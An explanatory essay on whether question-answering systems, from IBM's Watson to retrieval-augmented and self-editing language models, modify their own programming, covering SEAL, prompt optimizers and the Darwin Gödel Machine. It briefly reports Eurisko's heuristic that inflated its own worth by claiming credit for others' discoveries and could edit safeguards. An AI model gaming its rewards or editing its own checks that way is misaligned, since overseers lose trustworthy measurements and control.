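The table exaggerates the improvement over PIQUANT, because Watson could skip the clues it was least sure about. A fairer comparison uses the test by Chu-Carroll and colleagues, in which Watson answered about 71 percent of all questions correctly. That is still more than five times PIQUANT's score, though the test left out puzzles and some other special clues.

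After some early jumps, progress came in small, steady steps. By 2010 it was slowing, because the remaining problems were either very hard or so specialized that solving one improved only a few answers.

### What software did and what people did

| Task | Who or what did it | Part of Watson that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and revising components | Researchers | Code |
| Combining and compiling components | Systems engineers | Code |
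| Identifying classes of question | Researchers | Code |
| Setting the weights | Training software, which engineers started | Weights |
| Choosing features for rare classes of question | Software, using a method that researchers chose | Weights, since an omitted feature counts for nothing |
| Finding and preparing new sources | Researchers and engineers, with indexing software | Stored data |
| Making and checking the answer key | People | None directly |

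Retraining was the most automated task. Because the scorers overlapped so much, testing any change fairly required retraining the ranking models. The number of features Watson combined grew from two to 550. Nobody could have tuned the weights by hand for thousands of experiments, so Gondek and colleagues designed the training software to run without expert adjustment.

The rule for keeping a change depended on a measured result, so it was also nearly mechanical, and a program could have applied it. Deciding what to try was much harder to automate. Someone had to notice that a group of errors had a common cause, think of a remedy and write it as code. Ferrucci and Brown describe this research as the most expensive part of the process and say it typically needed highly trained specialists in fields such as language processing and machine learning. People wrote the changes to Watson, though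 some later programs write changes to their own code and test them in a similar loop.

### Adapting Watson to TREC questions

In mid-2008, IBM and Carnegie Mellon tested whether DeepQA could handle questions from outside *Jeopardy!*. Without any adaptation, it correctly answered only about 35 percent of TREC questions, even though they are simpler in form than *Jeopardy!* clues.

The researchers first added components from PIQUANT and OpenEphyra. Some of these identified the type of answer a question required, and others searched the text for things of that type. The researchers found and installed them in a few weeks. They then trained a ranking model on TREC questions, because some of Watson's scorers were more useful for TREC than for *Jeopardy!* and others less so. Accuracy rose to more than 60 percent. PIQUANT and OpenEphyra had both scored below 50 percent, although their developers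 had built them for TREC questions.

IBM repeated the experiment in 2010 with an improved DeepQA, and this time accuracy rose from 51 to 67 percent. The researchers had also added a transfer-learning step, like the one for Final Jeopardy, that started from the *Jeopardy!* model.

The score before adaptation had increased from about 35 to 51 percent, even though most of the work in between was aimed at *Jeopardy!*. Some of that work therefore seems to have improved question answering in general, assuming the two sets of TREC questions were about equally difficult.

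The published results do not show how much of each gain came from retraining, which software did, and how much came from the added components, which people chose and installed. Even if retraining produced nearly all of the gain, researchers supplied the TREC questions and answers and started the training; Watson did not detect the change in questions and adapt itself.

### Adapting Watson to medicine

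Using Watson in medicine required larger changes. Slides on NIST's website, by a physician who helped train Watson, describe three kinds of adaptation, which correspond closely to three parts of the system.

For *content adaptation*, the team added medical textbooks, journals, clinical guidelines and reference works such as the *Merck Manual* to Watson's stored data. Software labeled medical concepts using a standard vocabulary, the Unified Medical Language System, and searched the web for related passages, as it had for *Jeopardy!*. People also had to weigh reliability against recency, because the newest medical findings are often the least certain.

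*Training adaptation* changed the weights. The team had 5,000 questions from Doctor's Dilemma, a quiz competition run by the American College of Physicians. One question was which gene's mutations cause familial adenomatous polyposis, an inherited bowel disease, and the answer is the APC gene. Training on questions like this determined how much each scorer should count in medicine.

*Functional adaptation* changed the code. Programmers added new components for analyzing medical questions, finding candidate answers and evaluating the evidence for them.

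The team tested the system on 188 unseen Doctor's Dilemma questions. The margin of error for a sample of that size is up to about 7 percentage points, compared with about 2 points for the sets of more than 2,000 clues that IBM used for *Jeopardy!*. Small improvements would therefore have been hard to distinguish from chance.

Unlike Doctor's Dilemma questions, patient records don't look like *Jeopardy!* clues. They contain misspellings, inconsistent abbreviations and long passages that doctors have copied from earlier notes. Problem lists can contradict themselves because physicians add new problems but seldom delete old ones. A patient's symptoms also change over time, and the slides include the ability to handle such changes among the things Watson still needed. As with the date scorer, new weights could not make up for a missing component.

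IEEE Spectrum's *IBM’s Watson Goes to Med School* quotes someone who worked on the details of the medical training: "This is nothing close to a plug and play."

### Watson for Oncology

Watson for Oncology, IBM's best-known medical product, recommended treatments for cancer patients. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York trained it. Early in the project, according to InformationWeek's *IBM Watson Finally Graduates Medical School*, the lung cancer specialist Mark Kris helped develop training cases that focused on 14 to 20 pieces of data.

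Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, an investigation by the medical news site STAT, describes a later training session on bladder cancer. Three oncologists and five IBM engineers went through possible cases and decided which treatments the system should show in green (recommended), orange (an alternative) or red (not recommended). In some cases they had little evidence. The system also searched medical literature, but only to support its recommendations, which came from the training the doctors gave it. It did not learn from whether patients lived or died.

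When treatment guidelines for metastatic lung cancer changed within a week, the system could not revise its advice by itself. Kris said people had to add the new literature and cases, and that keeping the system up to date had "been a struggle".

Ferrucci and Brown had expected adaptation to take less work as IBM accumulated components. That may have been true of the code, but the training still took a great deal of expert labor. After nearly six years of work by doctors and engineers, Watson for Oncology covered seven types of cancer. In most published studies, researchers measured how often its recommendations matched those of a hospital's own doctors. The rate was about 33 percent in an unpublished Danish study and as high as 96 percent for some cancers elsewhere. A high rate shows that the system could apply existing practice, but not that it could improve on it.

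Fortune (2018) reported that documents reviewed by STAT contained "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations", and that the training had used hypothetical cases instead of real patients' data. No patients had come to harm. IBM disputed the account and said the system was by then trained for 13 cancers. According to Advisory Board (2018), Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that the faulty recommendations came up during system testing and never went to patients. If that is right, people found the errors in test results, much as they did in the development loop.

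In January 2022, IBM agreed to sell health data and analytics assets from its Watson Health business to the private equity firm Francisco Partners, reportedly for more than $1 billion. *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm* (Ridley, 2022) notes that the deal left out IBM's core Watson technology. Francisco Partners completed the purchase that June and turned the assets into a new company called Merative (Francisco Partners, 2022).

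### Watson and the Urban Dictionary

IBM researchers made the changes that led Watson to swear and then stopped it, though the story can sound like a program changing itself against its makers' wishes. In about 2011, IBM researcher Eric Brown tried to teach Watson informal English by giving it the Urban Dictionary, a website where users define slang. Lev-Ram (2013), in *Teaching IBM's Watson the meaning of 'OMG'*, reports that Watson could not tell polite language from profanity and used the word "bullshit" in an answer to a researcher during tests. Brown's team of 35 built a filter to stop the swearing and removed the Urban Dictionary from Watson's memory.

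The dictionary may not have been the only source of the problem. Lev-Ram writes that Watson also picked up bad habits from Wikipedia, and does not say where the word in that answer came from. Wikipedia has an article with that word as its title, and Watson used Wikipedia titles as candidate answers, so deleting the dictionary might not have been enough. That could explain why the team also built a filter.

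People added and later deleted the stored data that made Watson's answers impolite. They also wrote the filter, which was new code. Watson's language got worse and then better without Watson changing any of its own instructions. Watson also could not detect the problem, because its scoring did not measure politeness.

### The verdict on Watson

The table applies the five questions to each part of the *Jeopardy!* system, including the changes that IBM made between versions.

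| Which part changed? | Who or what started the change? | Did it last? | Instructions or values? | Could Watson alter the procedure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Researchers and engineers | Yes | Instructions | No |
| Weights | Engineers, who ran the training software | Yes | Values | No |
| Stored data | Researchers, who chose sources for software to expand | Yes | Values | No |
| Settings | Researchers, with some help from training | Yes | Values | No |
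| Working state | Watson | At most until the end of the match | Values | No |

People made all the lasting changes to Watson's instructions. Watson did not modify its own programming in the strict sense, and the only changes it started by itself were temporary changes to values. *Clinical Decision Support* (Kohn, 2012), a set of slides by an IBM medical scientist, lists "static content" and the need for training questions with answers among the constraints of the *Jeopardy!* version.

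Even if Watson's weights count as code, engineers changed the program, because they started the training and decided which results to keep. People also started the process that added web passages to Watson's collection, which is the closest Watson came to a lasting change without a person choosing each item.

Watson did rewrite its own code if "Watson" includes the training software, the test questions and the researchers. But by the same reasoning, a spreadsheet program modifies itself whenever its manufacturer releases an update, so readers learn nothing from the claim about what the software can do.

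IBM could have moved Watson closer to self-modification fairly easily. Because retraining needed no expert adjustment, an engineer could have scheduled it to run after every game, using the correct answers the show revealed. Watson would then have changed its own weights, as the spam filter does every night. To meet the strict definition, it would also have needed a component that wrote and installed new scorers or rules. IBM's papers describe researchers doing that work and don't mention such a component.

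## Answering systems built on language models

IBM's researchers built Watson from many separate components, each written for one job. Most answering systems since then rely instead on a language model, a neural network trained to predict how a text continues. The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, adding each token to the text before predicting the next.

A language model learns many facts during training, so it can answer some questions without any other source. But facts stored in its weights are harder to correct than entries in a database, and the model sometimes writes false statements that read as smoothly as true ones. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) tried to reduce both problems by giving a language model a collection of text to search. *A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented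 Generation* (2025) divides this design into retrieving text from outside the model, generating an answer, and integrating the retrieved text with the knowledge already in the model's weights.

### Retrieval-augmented generation step by step

Lewis and colleagues' system worked as follows:

1. *Split the documents.* Software cut every article in a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into passages of 100 words, which gave 21 million passages.
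2. *Embed the passages.* A neural network turned each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that represents its content.
3. *Embed the question.* When a question arrived, another network turned it into a vector of the same length. Training had adjusted the two networks so that a question and a passage that answers it would get a high score when compared.
4. *Find the nearest passages.* The system looked for the passages whose vectors scored highest against the question's vector. Comparing the question with all 21 million would have been slow, so a special index found approximately the best ones.
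5. *Generate an answer.* A language model called BART, with 400 million weights, received the question together with a retrieved passage and wrote an answer.

The score in step 4 is an inner product, which the system computes by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the results. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the question "What is the capital of Australia?" has the vector (1, 2), and the system retrieves two passages.

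| Passage | Vector | Inner product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A history of Canberra | (0.4, 1.2) | 1 × 0.4 + 2 × 1.2 = 2.8 | 0.73 |
| A description of Sydney | (1.4, 0.2) | 1 × 1.4 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.8 | 0.27 |

The system calculates the probabilities in the last column by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total, so that they add up to 1. A higher probability means that the passage seems more relevant.

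The language model now considers the question with each passage separately. If *x* is the question, *y* a possible answer and *z* a passage, the probability of the answer is:

*p*(*y* | *x*) ≈ Σ *p*(*z* | *x*) × *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*)

The sum runs over the retrieved passages only, which is why the formula is an approximation. Suppose the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.90 after reading the history of Canberra and 0.30 after reading about Sydney. For "Sydney", the probabilities are 0.05 and 0.60. Then:

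- Canberra: 0.73 × 0.90 + 0.27 × 0.30 = 0.74
- Sydney: 0.73 × 0.05 + 0.27 × 0.60 = 0.20

The system answers "Canberra", although the model would have answered "Sydney" from the second passage alone. The model's own probability for each answer is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. If "Canberra" is split into the tokens "Can" and "berra", with probabilities of 0.92 and 0.98, their product is the 0.90 in the example.

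Lewis and colleagues also tried a version that applies the sum to each token instead of the whole answer, so that different passages can contribute to different parts of a sentence. They had it write *Jeopardy!* clues. For a clue about Hemingway, it relied on one passage when it began the title *The Sun Also Rises* and on another when it began *A Farewell to Arms*. After the first token of each title, the choice of passage hardly mattered. BART could complete both titles without any passages, so its weights already contained the titles.

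### What became of Watson's stages

Like Watson, the new design searched a prepared collection and weighed the results, but most of the components between those two steps were different.

| Watson | Lewis and colleagues' system |
|---|---|
| Collection prepared in advance | Kept, as 21 million passages |
| Parser, focus, answer type and relation detection | Replaced by the question's embedding |
| Text search by matching words | Kept as a search, but one that compares vectors |
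| Extracting candidate answers and filtering them | Replaced by a model that writes the answer |
| Dozens of scorers and a new search for each candidate | Replaced by the model's probabilities |
| Combining evidence from several passages | Kept, as a weighted sum |
| Merging different names for the same answer | No counterpart, so "JFK" and "John F. Kennedy" compete |

On Natural Questions, a standard set of test questions, the system got 44.5 percent right. An earlier system with separate components for re-ranking passages and extracting answers got 41.5 percent. A much larger language model, with 11 billion weights but no search, got 36.6 percent. A system could therefore get a top result in 2020 without the separate components, but search was still useful.

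The system wrote its answers instead of extracting them, so it could sometimes recover from a failed search, which Watson could not. It correctly answered 11.8 percent of the Natural Questions items for which no retrieved passage contained the answer, presumably by combining clues in the passages with facts in its weights.

When the researchers replaced the vector search with a conventional search that matched words, accuracy on the Natural Questions development set fell from 44.0 to 31.8 percent. But the word-based search did slightly better at checking factual claims, perhaps because the claims contained many names.

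Training also replaced much of the work programmers had done for Watson. It jointly adjusted the language model and the network that embeds questions, using only questions and their answers, without labels showing which passage to retrieve. The search network had used such labels in its earlier training. No programmer wrote rules for dates or grammatical subjects. Anyone who counts weights as code would therefore say that training produced much more of this system than of Watson. But researchers started that training too, and it ended before anyone asked the system a question.

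### Four designs

Developers have since built on this plan in several ways. The table applies the five questions to four designs, ordered from the one that changes least to the one that changes most.

| Design | What changes? | What starts the change? | Does it last? | Instructions or values? | Can it alter the procedure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed retrieval around a frozen model | Working state | The user's question | No | Values | No |
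| Model trained to search | Weights, before release | Engineers | Yes | Values | No |
| Assistant with lasting memory | Saved notes | The user or the assistant | Until someone deletes them | Mostly values | Usually not |
| Pipeline with automatically rewritten prompts | Prompts, and sometimes code | Usually engineers, who run the optimizer | Yes | Instructions, if prompts count | Usually not |

### Fixed retrieval around a frozen model

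In the simplest design, ordinary code searches once for each question, adds the passages it finds to the prompt and sends the prompt to a frozen model, one whose weights do not change while people use it. The passages and the answer are working state.

Changing the collection can still change the system's answers a great deal. Lewis and colleagues listed 82 political offices, such as president of Peru, whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018. They asked the same trained system who held each office, with a copy of Wikipedia from one date or the other as its collection.

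| Copy of Wikipedia | Correct for 2016 leaders | Correct for 2018 leaders |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 70% | 4% |
| December 2018 | 12% | 68% |

The researchers had replaced one file of stored data with another, but someone who saw only the answers would think the system had learned two years of politics. The same thing happens on a smaller scale when a user uploads a report and asks questions about it.

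*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) points out a limit of this arrangement. The knowledge stays outside the model, which can use only as much of it as fits into its context window, the amount of text it can process at one time. A company could store a million reports this way, but the model would receive only a few pages of them for any one question.

### Training a model to search

A single search using the user's question as the query is unnecessary for "What is 7 times 8?" and inadequate for a question with several steps. Developers can instead train the model to write its own queries. For the clue about the northernmost country without US diplomatic relations, such a model might first search for a list of these countries, read the results, and then search for each one's location.

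Search-R1, a 2025 method, uses reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behavior that earned a reward. While answering a question, the model can write a search query at any point. The scaffold runs the search, inserts the results into the text, and lets the model continue. When the model gives a final answer, software compares it with an answer key and computes a reward. Over many questions, training adjusts the weights so that the model produces more of the searches that led to correct answers.

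Models that decide whether to search are slightly older. *Towards Knowledge-Grounded Natural Language Understanding and Generation* (2024) describes one that writes "reflection tokens". Some mark whether a search would help, and others critique the model's own output so that the system can choose the best version.

Once training ends, the weights in this design are usually fixed, as in the previous one. The model may search twice for one question and five times for the next, and it may abandon a query that returned nothing useful. The queries and results are temporary working state, like LUNAR's disposable programs, so these adjustments don't revise the system's method. If the model gets the same question tomorrow, it starts again from the same weights.

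### An assistant that keeps notes

An assistant with lasting memory carries information from one conversation into later ones. Suppose a user mentions that she is a vegetarian. The model writes a short note, and the scaffold saves it. When she asks for a restaurant recommendation a week later, the scaffold adds the note to the prompt. The model's answer now leaves out steakhouses because of the note, although its weights haven't changed.

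If the model wrote the note without being asked, the system started a lasting change on its own. But a fact about a user's diet is stored data, like the facts that Green and Raphael expected every question-answering system to accept.

A note such as "Always give distances in kilometers" is harder to classify. The model treats it much like a line that a developer put in the prompt, and a developer who wanted the same result would have to write an instruction. By that standard, the assistant has added an instruction to its own program, which is a weak form of self-modification under the strict definition. Like NELL's inference rules, the note has a limited reach. It can change what the model writes, but not the code that saves notes and inserts them into prompts, unless the assistant also has permission to edit that code.

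Ren and colleagues observe that changes to a scaffold are typically faster and easier to reverse than changes to a model's weights. This suggests a simple way to check claims that an assistant has "learned" something from its user. If someone deletes the saved notes and the old behavior returns, the change was in the notes. A developer might also use conversations to train a later model. That would change weights, but engineers would have started the change.

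### Letting software rewrite the prompts

The wording of a prompt can affect a system's accuracy, and finding good wording by hand is slow. DSPy, a programming framework that Stanford researchers released in 2023, lets a developer describe the stages of a pipeline, supply some example questions and choose a measure of success. An optimizer then tries different instructions and worked examples for each stage and keeps the combination that scores best.

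Suppose a pipeline begins with the prompt "Answer the question using the passages" and gets 60 of 100 practice questions right. Many of the wrong answers name both Canberra and Sydney. An optimizer tries the prompt "Give one answer, and choose the passage that addresses the question directly", and the score rises to 72. It keeps the new prompt and tries to improve it. GEPA, an optimizer from 2025, has a language model examine records of failed attempts and suggest such revisions. It keeps several good prompts that succeed on different examples instead of only the best one.

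This resembles IBM's development loop for Watson, except that software also proposes and writes the fixes. But each fix is usually an English sentence, while IBM's researchers could add an entirely new component.

When the optimizer is part of the running system and installs its own results, the system makes a lasting change to its own prompts. If prompts count as instructions, it has changed its own instructions. The pipeline has not modified itself if engineers run the optimizer separately and install the new prompt.

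*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026) describes a design that depends less on that proviso. A single frozen model uses a scaffold to play text-based games. The same model rewrites that scaffold, including its prompts, tools and memory, and tests the new version in the games. After each cycle, it can revise the strategy that guides the rewriting, including how it chooses which old version to build on. Only the model's weights, the scoring and the outer layer that carries out those revisions stay fixed.

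This system can change its instructions and part of the procedure for changing them, so it meets the strict definition if the rewriting loop counts as part of the program. The average progress score rose by 39.3 points in one set of games and by 15 to 33 points in three others, but these were the same games that had guided the rewriting. Zhou held back a fifth of the tasks in an easier set, and the best scaffolds scored 0.98 and 1.00 out of 1 on the unseen tasks in two groups. Rewriting the scaffold did not help in a game that was too hard for the model.

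Zhou also cites research in which automatically rewritten scaffolds did no better than simply giving a model more computation for each task, and worked poorly on new tasks. This is a reason to test any optimized pipeline on questions the optimizer has never used, as IBM did with its blind questions. None of Zhou's tests involved answering factual questions.

### A general model behind a question box

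A user cannot tell these designs apart by their interfaces, because all of them can present the same empty box for a question. The interface was a better guide to older systems such as BASEBALL, which its programmers built to answer only questions about baseball.

Lewis and colleagues' design was already less specialized, since it could be trained separately to answer questions, write *Jeopardy!* clues and check factual claims. Many current answering products go further by using a general model that can also translate, summarize and write code when prompted. A shop might put such a model behind a box labeled "Ask about your order" to show customers what to ask, but the label doesn't limit what the model can do.

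The box also hides the scaffold. Zhou notes that the same model can perform very differently with different scaffolds. The scaffold also determines what the model can change. Suppose two companies use the same frozen model. One gives it a tool for searching a help center. The other also gives it a tool for editing files, including the file that holds its prompt. Both products could give the same answer about Australia's capital, but only the second could make a lasting change to its own instructions.

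A language model asked whether it can change its own programming may write a plausible answer that does not match the software around it, so its answer is not reliable evidence. Better evidence would be a list of the product's tools, what each one is allowed to write to, and whether the changes last into the next conversation.

### SEAL: a model that writes its own training examples

None of the four designs changes the model's weights once people start using the system. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, tried to let a model update its own weights with new information. In their method, SEAL, the model writes a "self-edit", which is text for its own training and sometimes also the training settings.

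For question answering, the researchers wanted the model to learn a passage and later answer questions about it without seeing it again. Training the model on the passage alone hardly helped, so SEAL has the model first write out what follows from the passage. If a passage reports that Australia built Canberra as a compromise between Sydney and Melbourne, the model might write "Neither Sydney nor Melbourne is the capital of Australia."

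SEAL learns to write useful self-edits in a loop:

1. Give the model a passage and ask for a list of its implications.
2. Have it write five different lists.
3. For each list, train a copy of the model on the passage and the list.
4. Take the passage away and test each copy on questions about it.
5. Train the original model to write more lists like the one that produced the best copy.

The researchers used Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights, and passages from SQuAD, a set of Wikipedia passages with questions. They ran the loop twice, on 50 passages each time. They tested every list three times, so each round required 750 small training runs (50 passages × 5 lists × 3 tests) and took about six hours on two high-end processors. To save computation, they trained a small set of added weights in each run instead of the whole model.

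They then tested the model on 200 new passages with 974 questions. In one version, the model learned from one passage at a time, starting from the same weights each time. In the other, it learned from all 200 together.

| Training material | Correct, one passage at a time | Correct, 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's lists, before the loop | 39.7% | 41.0% |
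| Passage and lists by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and the model's lists, after the loop (SEAL) | 47.0% | 43.8% |

The loop raised accuracy by 7.3 points for single passages and by 2.8 points for all 200 together. SEAL also did slightly better than training on lists by GPT-4.1, a much larger model. For single passages, its lead was 0.7 points, or about seven of the 974 questions, which is too few to show that SEAL's lists were better. Matching a larger model's lists is still notable because SEAL's model wrote its own training text, which answers a doubt that *Continually self-improving AI* raises about an earlier method. In that method, GPT-4 wrote the training text for a weaker model, so the weaker model may only have been copying a stronger teacher.

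A small change to the instruction's wording, made by a person, helped more than the loop did. When the researchers asked for "a long list" instead of "a list", accuracy on single passages rose from 39.7 to 49.3 percent before the model had learned anything from rewards. Asking the model to rewrite the passage in different ways gave 49.4 percent, and two rounds of the loop raised that to 55.6 percent. Across the five instructions the researchers tried, the loop added between 2.5 and 11.4 points.

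### What SEAL could change

In the question-answering test, the model controlled only the text of its training examples. The researchers chose the passages, the instruction for writing the lists, and settings such as the learning rate, which determines how much each training step changes the weights. GPT-4.1 graded the answers.

In a different test, on visual puzzles from a set called ARC, a smaller model chose its own training settings. It picked the learning rate, the number of passes through the examples, and ways to create more examples, such as rotating a puzzle. After training on 11 puzzles, the model used its chosen settings to answer correctly in 72.5 percent of 40 attempts on 8 new puzzles, compared with 20 percent before that training. The researchers had selected puzzles that the model could solve with good settings, and it solved all of them with the best settings designed by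 people.

SEAL therefore comes closer than Watson to changing its own learning procedure. Using the results of earlier training to choose a better learning rate is meta-learning as Bringsjord and Govindarajulu define it. But the model could choose only among options the researchers had provided. It could not replace the training algorithm, change how the reward worked or decide to learn something the researchers had not given it. By the strict definition, SEAL does not modify its own programming, because it permanently changes only its weights. If weights count as code, SEAL is one of the better examples of self-modification, since the model writes the material that determines its new weights.

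The method also needs questions and answers for every passage during the loop. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write these questions itself while it still has the passage. People would then have one less job to do, but the model's misunderstandings could affect the test.

### Forgetting

Training a language model on new material can make it lose what it learned earlier, because the training changes weights that older answers depend on. This is called catastrophic forgetting. When Zweiger and colleagues updated the model on one passage after another, its accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined, although it did not collapse within eight updates. A search index doesn't have this problem, because adding a passage leaves the others unchanged.

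Longer sequences of updates give worse results. In *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026) updated a similar model on 100 passages in turn, using their own version of SEAL's procedure. They also tried a new method in which the model chooses up to 10 of its 28 layers to update. They used reinforcement learning to reward choices that helped the model learn the new passage without losing the old ones.

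| Method | Correct just after each update | Correct on earlier passages after all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 28.17% | 28.17% |
| SEAL's procedure | 13.70% | 1.30% |
| Always updating the last 10 layers | 28.78% | 20.10% |
| Model chooses the layers | 35.40% | 20.46% |

Choosing layers clearly helped the model learn new passages, but the model retained hardly more than when the researchers fixed the last ten layers. Every updating method also left the model worse at these questions than if it had never studied the passages. On this evidence, replacing documents in a search index is still the safer method for a product that has to keep up with new facts.

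*Continually self-improving AI* describes another remedy, which is to mix some of the model's original training data with the new material. This requires access to the original data or something like it, and someone has to decide how much to include.

### Giving the model more control

SEAL's fixed instruction was a limit, since changing one word of it had made such a difference. In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026) let a model write the instruction and choose the main training settings. In one version, they also showed it the two best and two worst instructions so far, starting with some that people had written for SEAL.

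That version first chose a learning rate so high that training ruined the model, and accuracy on the test passages fell to 4.4 percent. Two rounds later, with the failures included in its record of earlier instructions, it recovered to 45.1 percent, then slipped to 36.5 percent. Without that record, the model never got above 28.7 percent. The best human-written instruction reached 50.3 percent in the same experiment.

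The model's proposals also became more alike, and by the end the five instructions it wrote in each round were almost the same. They mostly combined the two best human-written instructions it had seen. With more control over its own training, this model still did not find a better method than people had already found. The training algorithm remained fixed throughout.

Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, removed the training algorithm. They gave an open 27-billion-weight model access to its own weights and to its graded answers on practice math problems. The model wrote short programs that changed some of the weights directly, ran the edited version on practice problems, and decided whether to submit the edit. The software blocked ordinary training, so the model had to work out each change itself.

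In the best of eight sessions, the model raised one kind of value by 0.5 in every layer of a certain type, and its accuracy on 490 new problems rose from 57.2 to 63.8 percent. This helped mainly because fewer answers ran past the length limit. On one problem, the original model had repeated the same sentence 549 times without giving an answer. The edit therefore seems to have made the model better at finishing its answers without adding to its knowledge. The model withdrew its edit in five of the eight sessions.

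Smaller models in the same family could not do this. One with 2 billion weights made no edit, and one with 9 billion submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5 percent to zero.

Fan and colleagues' model comes closer to rewriting itself than SEAL's does, because it determines its new weights directly rather than through a learning rule. The programs it writes are temporary, like LUNAR's, but the changes they make to the weights can last. People still started each session, supplied the practice problems and set the rules for testing edits. The improvements did not accumulate, because every session began with the original weights and each edit the model submitted replaced the previous one.

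## Programs that do rewrite their own code

SEAL changes a model's weights, and prompt optimizers change its prompts. Other programs edit their own code, save the result and build on it. The idea is older than Watson. Letting a program edit itself has proved easier than getting it to tell good edits from bad ones, a difficulty Turing pointed out in 1947.

### Eurisko

Douglas Lenat developed Eurisko at Stanford University in the late 1970s and early 1980s. The program used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to explore subjects such as elementary mathematics. One heuristic might suggest looking at extreme cases. Eurisko represented its heuristics in the same way as the concepts it studied, so one heuristic could examine and rewrite another. If a heuristic kept wasting time because it was too general, Eurisko could write a narrower version and use that instead.

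Eurisko made these changes itself, they lasted, and they altered rules that the program carried out, so it meets the strict definition of self-modification. Watson, which came about thirty years later, does not. Eurisko could not have played *Jeopardy!*, so a program's ability to rewrite its own rules is little indication of how well it answers questions.

In 1981, Lenat used Eurisko to design a fleet for a national tournament of the war game *Traveller*, and won. He gave himself about 60 percent of the credit and Eurisko 40 percent, because he had regularly gone through its results and thrown out the bad ideas.

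Eurisko gave each heuristic a number for its worth. One new heuristic soon had nearly the highest possible value. Lenat found that whenever another heuristic made a valuable discovery, this one added its own name to the list of discoverers. The heuristics could edit almost all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard against this, so Lenat eventually prevented them from editing a small part of the program.

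### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, would avoid bad edits by requiring a mathematical proof that each one is worthwhile. Schmidhuber's overview *2006* (2007) lists what the machine's first program would contain:

- axioms (starting assumptions) that describe the machine's hardware, its own software and whatever it knows about its surroundings
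- a utility function, which gives a number for how well the machine is doing
- a proof searcher, which systematically generates pairs consisting of a proof and a program

The machine runs the paired program when the searcher finds a proof that doing so would rewrite the machine's software for the better. The rewrite can change any part of the software, including the proof searcher. The Gödel machine is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how a mathematical formula can refer to itself.

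A proof that the new software is better than the old is not enough. According to *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber's original paper, the machine must also prove that it would not do better to continue looking for a different rewrite. The condition is:

expected utility of switching now > expected utility of continuing the search

Suppose a machine has 1,000 hours left to run and answers 10 questions an hour correctly. It has found a rewrite that would raise this to 12. Assume for simplicity that it can switch only once. Switching now would give 12,000 correct answers. If another 100 hours of searching would produce a rewrite that gets 13 an hour right, waiting would give 100 × 10 + 900 × 13 = 12,700, so the machine should keep searching. If the search would take 500 hours, waiting would give 500 × 10 + 500 × 13 = 11,500, so the machine should switch now.

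A programmer could estimate these numbers, but a Gödel machine would have to derive the comparison from its axioms, which is rarely possible for a complex program. For example, an extra tool for running tests may help a language model, or may worsen its results if its training did not prepare it to use one. Nobody has axioms from which to prove how a new tool will affect a model with billions of weights, or which tasks users will give it.

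Schmidhuber calls each rewrite "globally optimal", meaning that the machine cannot get stuck with a small improvement that rules out a larger one. This holds only for improvements that the machine can prove are useful. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, he adds that if no provably useful rewrite exists, humans will not find one either. They may still find a useful rewrite that nobody can prove is useful, and programmers usually improve software this way. For example, IBM's researchers kept a new scorer because Watson did better on test questions with it, without proving that it was an improvement.

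### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced proofs with tests. Their system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a frozen language model and a scaffold written in the programming language Python. The agent has a tool for running commands and another for viewing or replacing whole files. The system then repeats five steps:

1. *Choose a parent.* The system picks an agent from its archive, which at first contains only the starting agent.
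2. *Propose a change.* A separate language model reads the parent's code and the record of a task it failed, then describes one general improvement.
3. *Edit the code.* The parent treats this description as a programming task and makes the change to its own code. The result is a new agent, the child.
4. *Test the child.* The child tries 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it tries 50 more, and on one of the two benchmarks the best children get another 140.
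5. *Store the child.* If the child can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it did worse than its parent.

The first step favors agents that score well and have few children. It gives each agent a weight and chooses in proportion to the weights:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + number of working children)

An agent that solves 50 percent of its tasks and has four working children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. An agent that solves 30 percent and has no children gets 0.12 × 1 = 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to choose the weaker agent. This lets it return to neglected versions that may lead to better agents. Two of the changes on the way to the best agent temporarily lowered the score.

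The edits changed instructions, not just values. The starting agent could only replace whole files, but later agents could view selected lines and replace a few words. One edit added code that makes the agent try again, up to three attempts in all, when its proposed fix changes nothing except test files.

The system as a whole meets the strict definition because it makes lasting changes to the code it uses, although no individual agent modifies itself. The parent stays in the archive unchanged, and only the child has the new code. Ren and colleagues describe Gödel Agent, which is closer to changing itself in place. It uses monkey patching, which replaces parts of a program while the program is running. These changes disappear when the program closes unless something saves them.

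### How much self-editing helped

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on two standard sets of programming tasks. SWE-bench Verified contains real problems from open-source Python projects, and Polyglot contains exercises in several programming languages. After 80 rounds of editing, the best agent solved 50 percent of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20 percent for the starting agent. The researchers also tested versions of the system with one feature removed or changed.

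| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| No archive, always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
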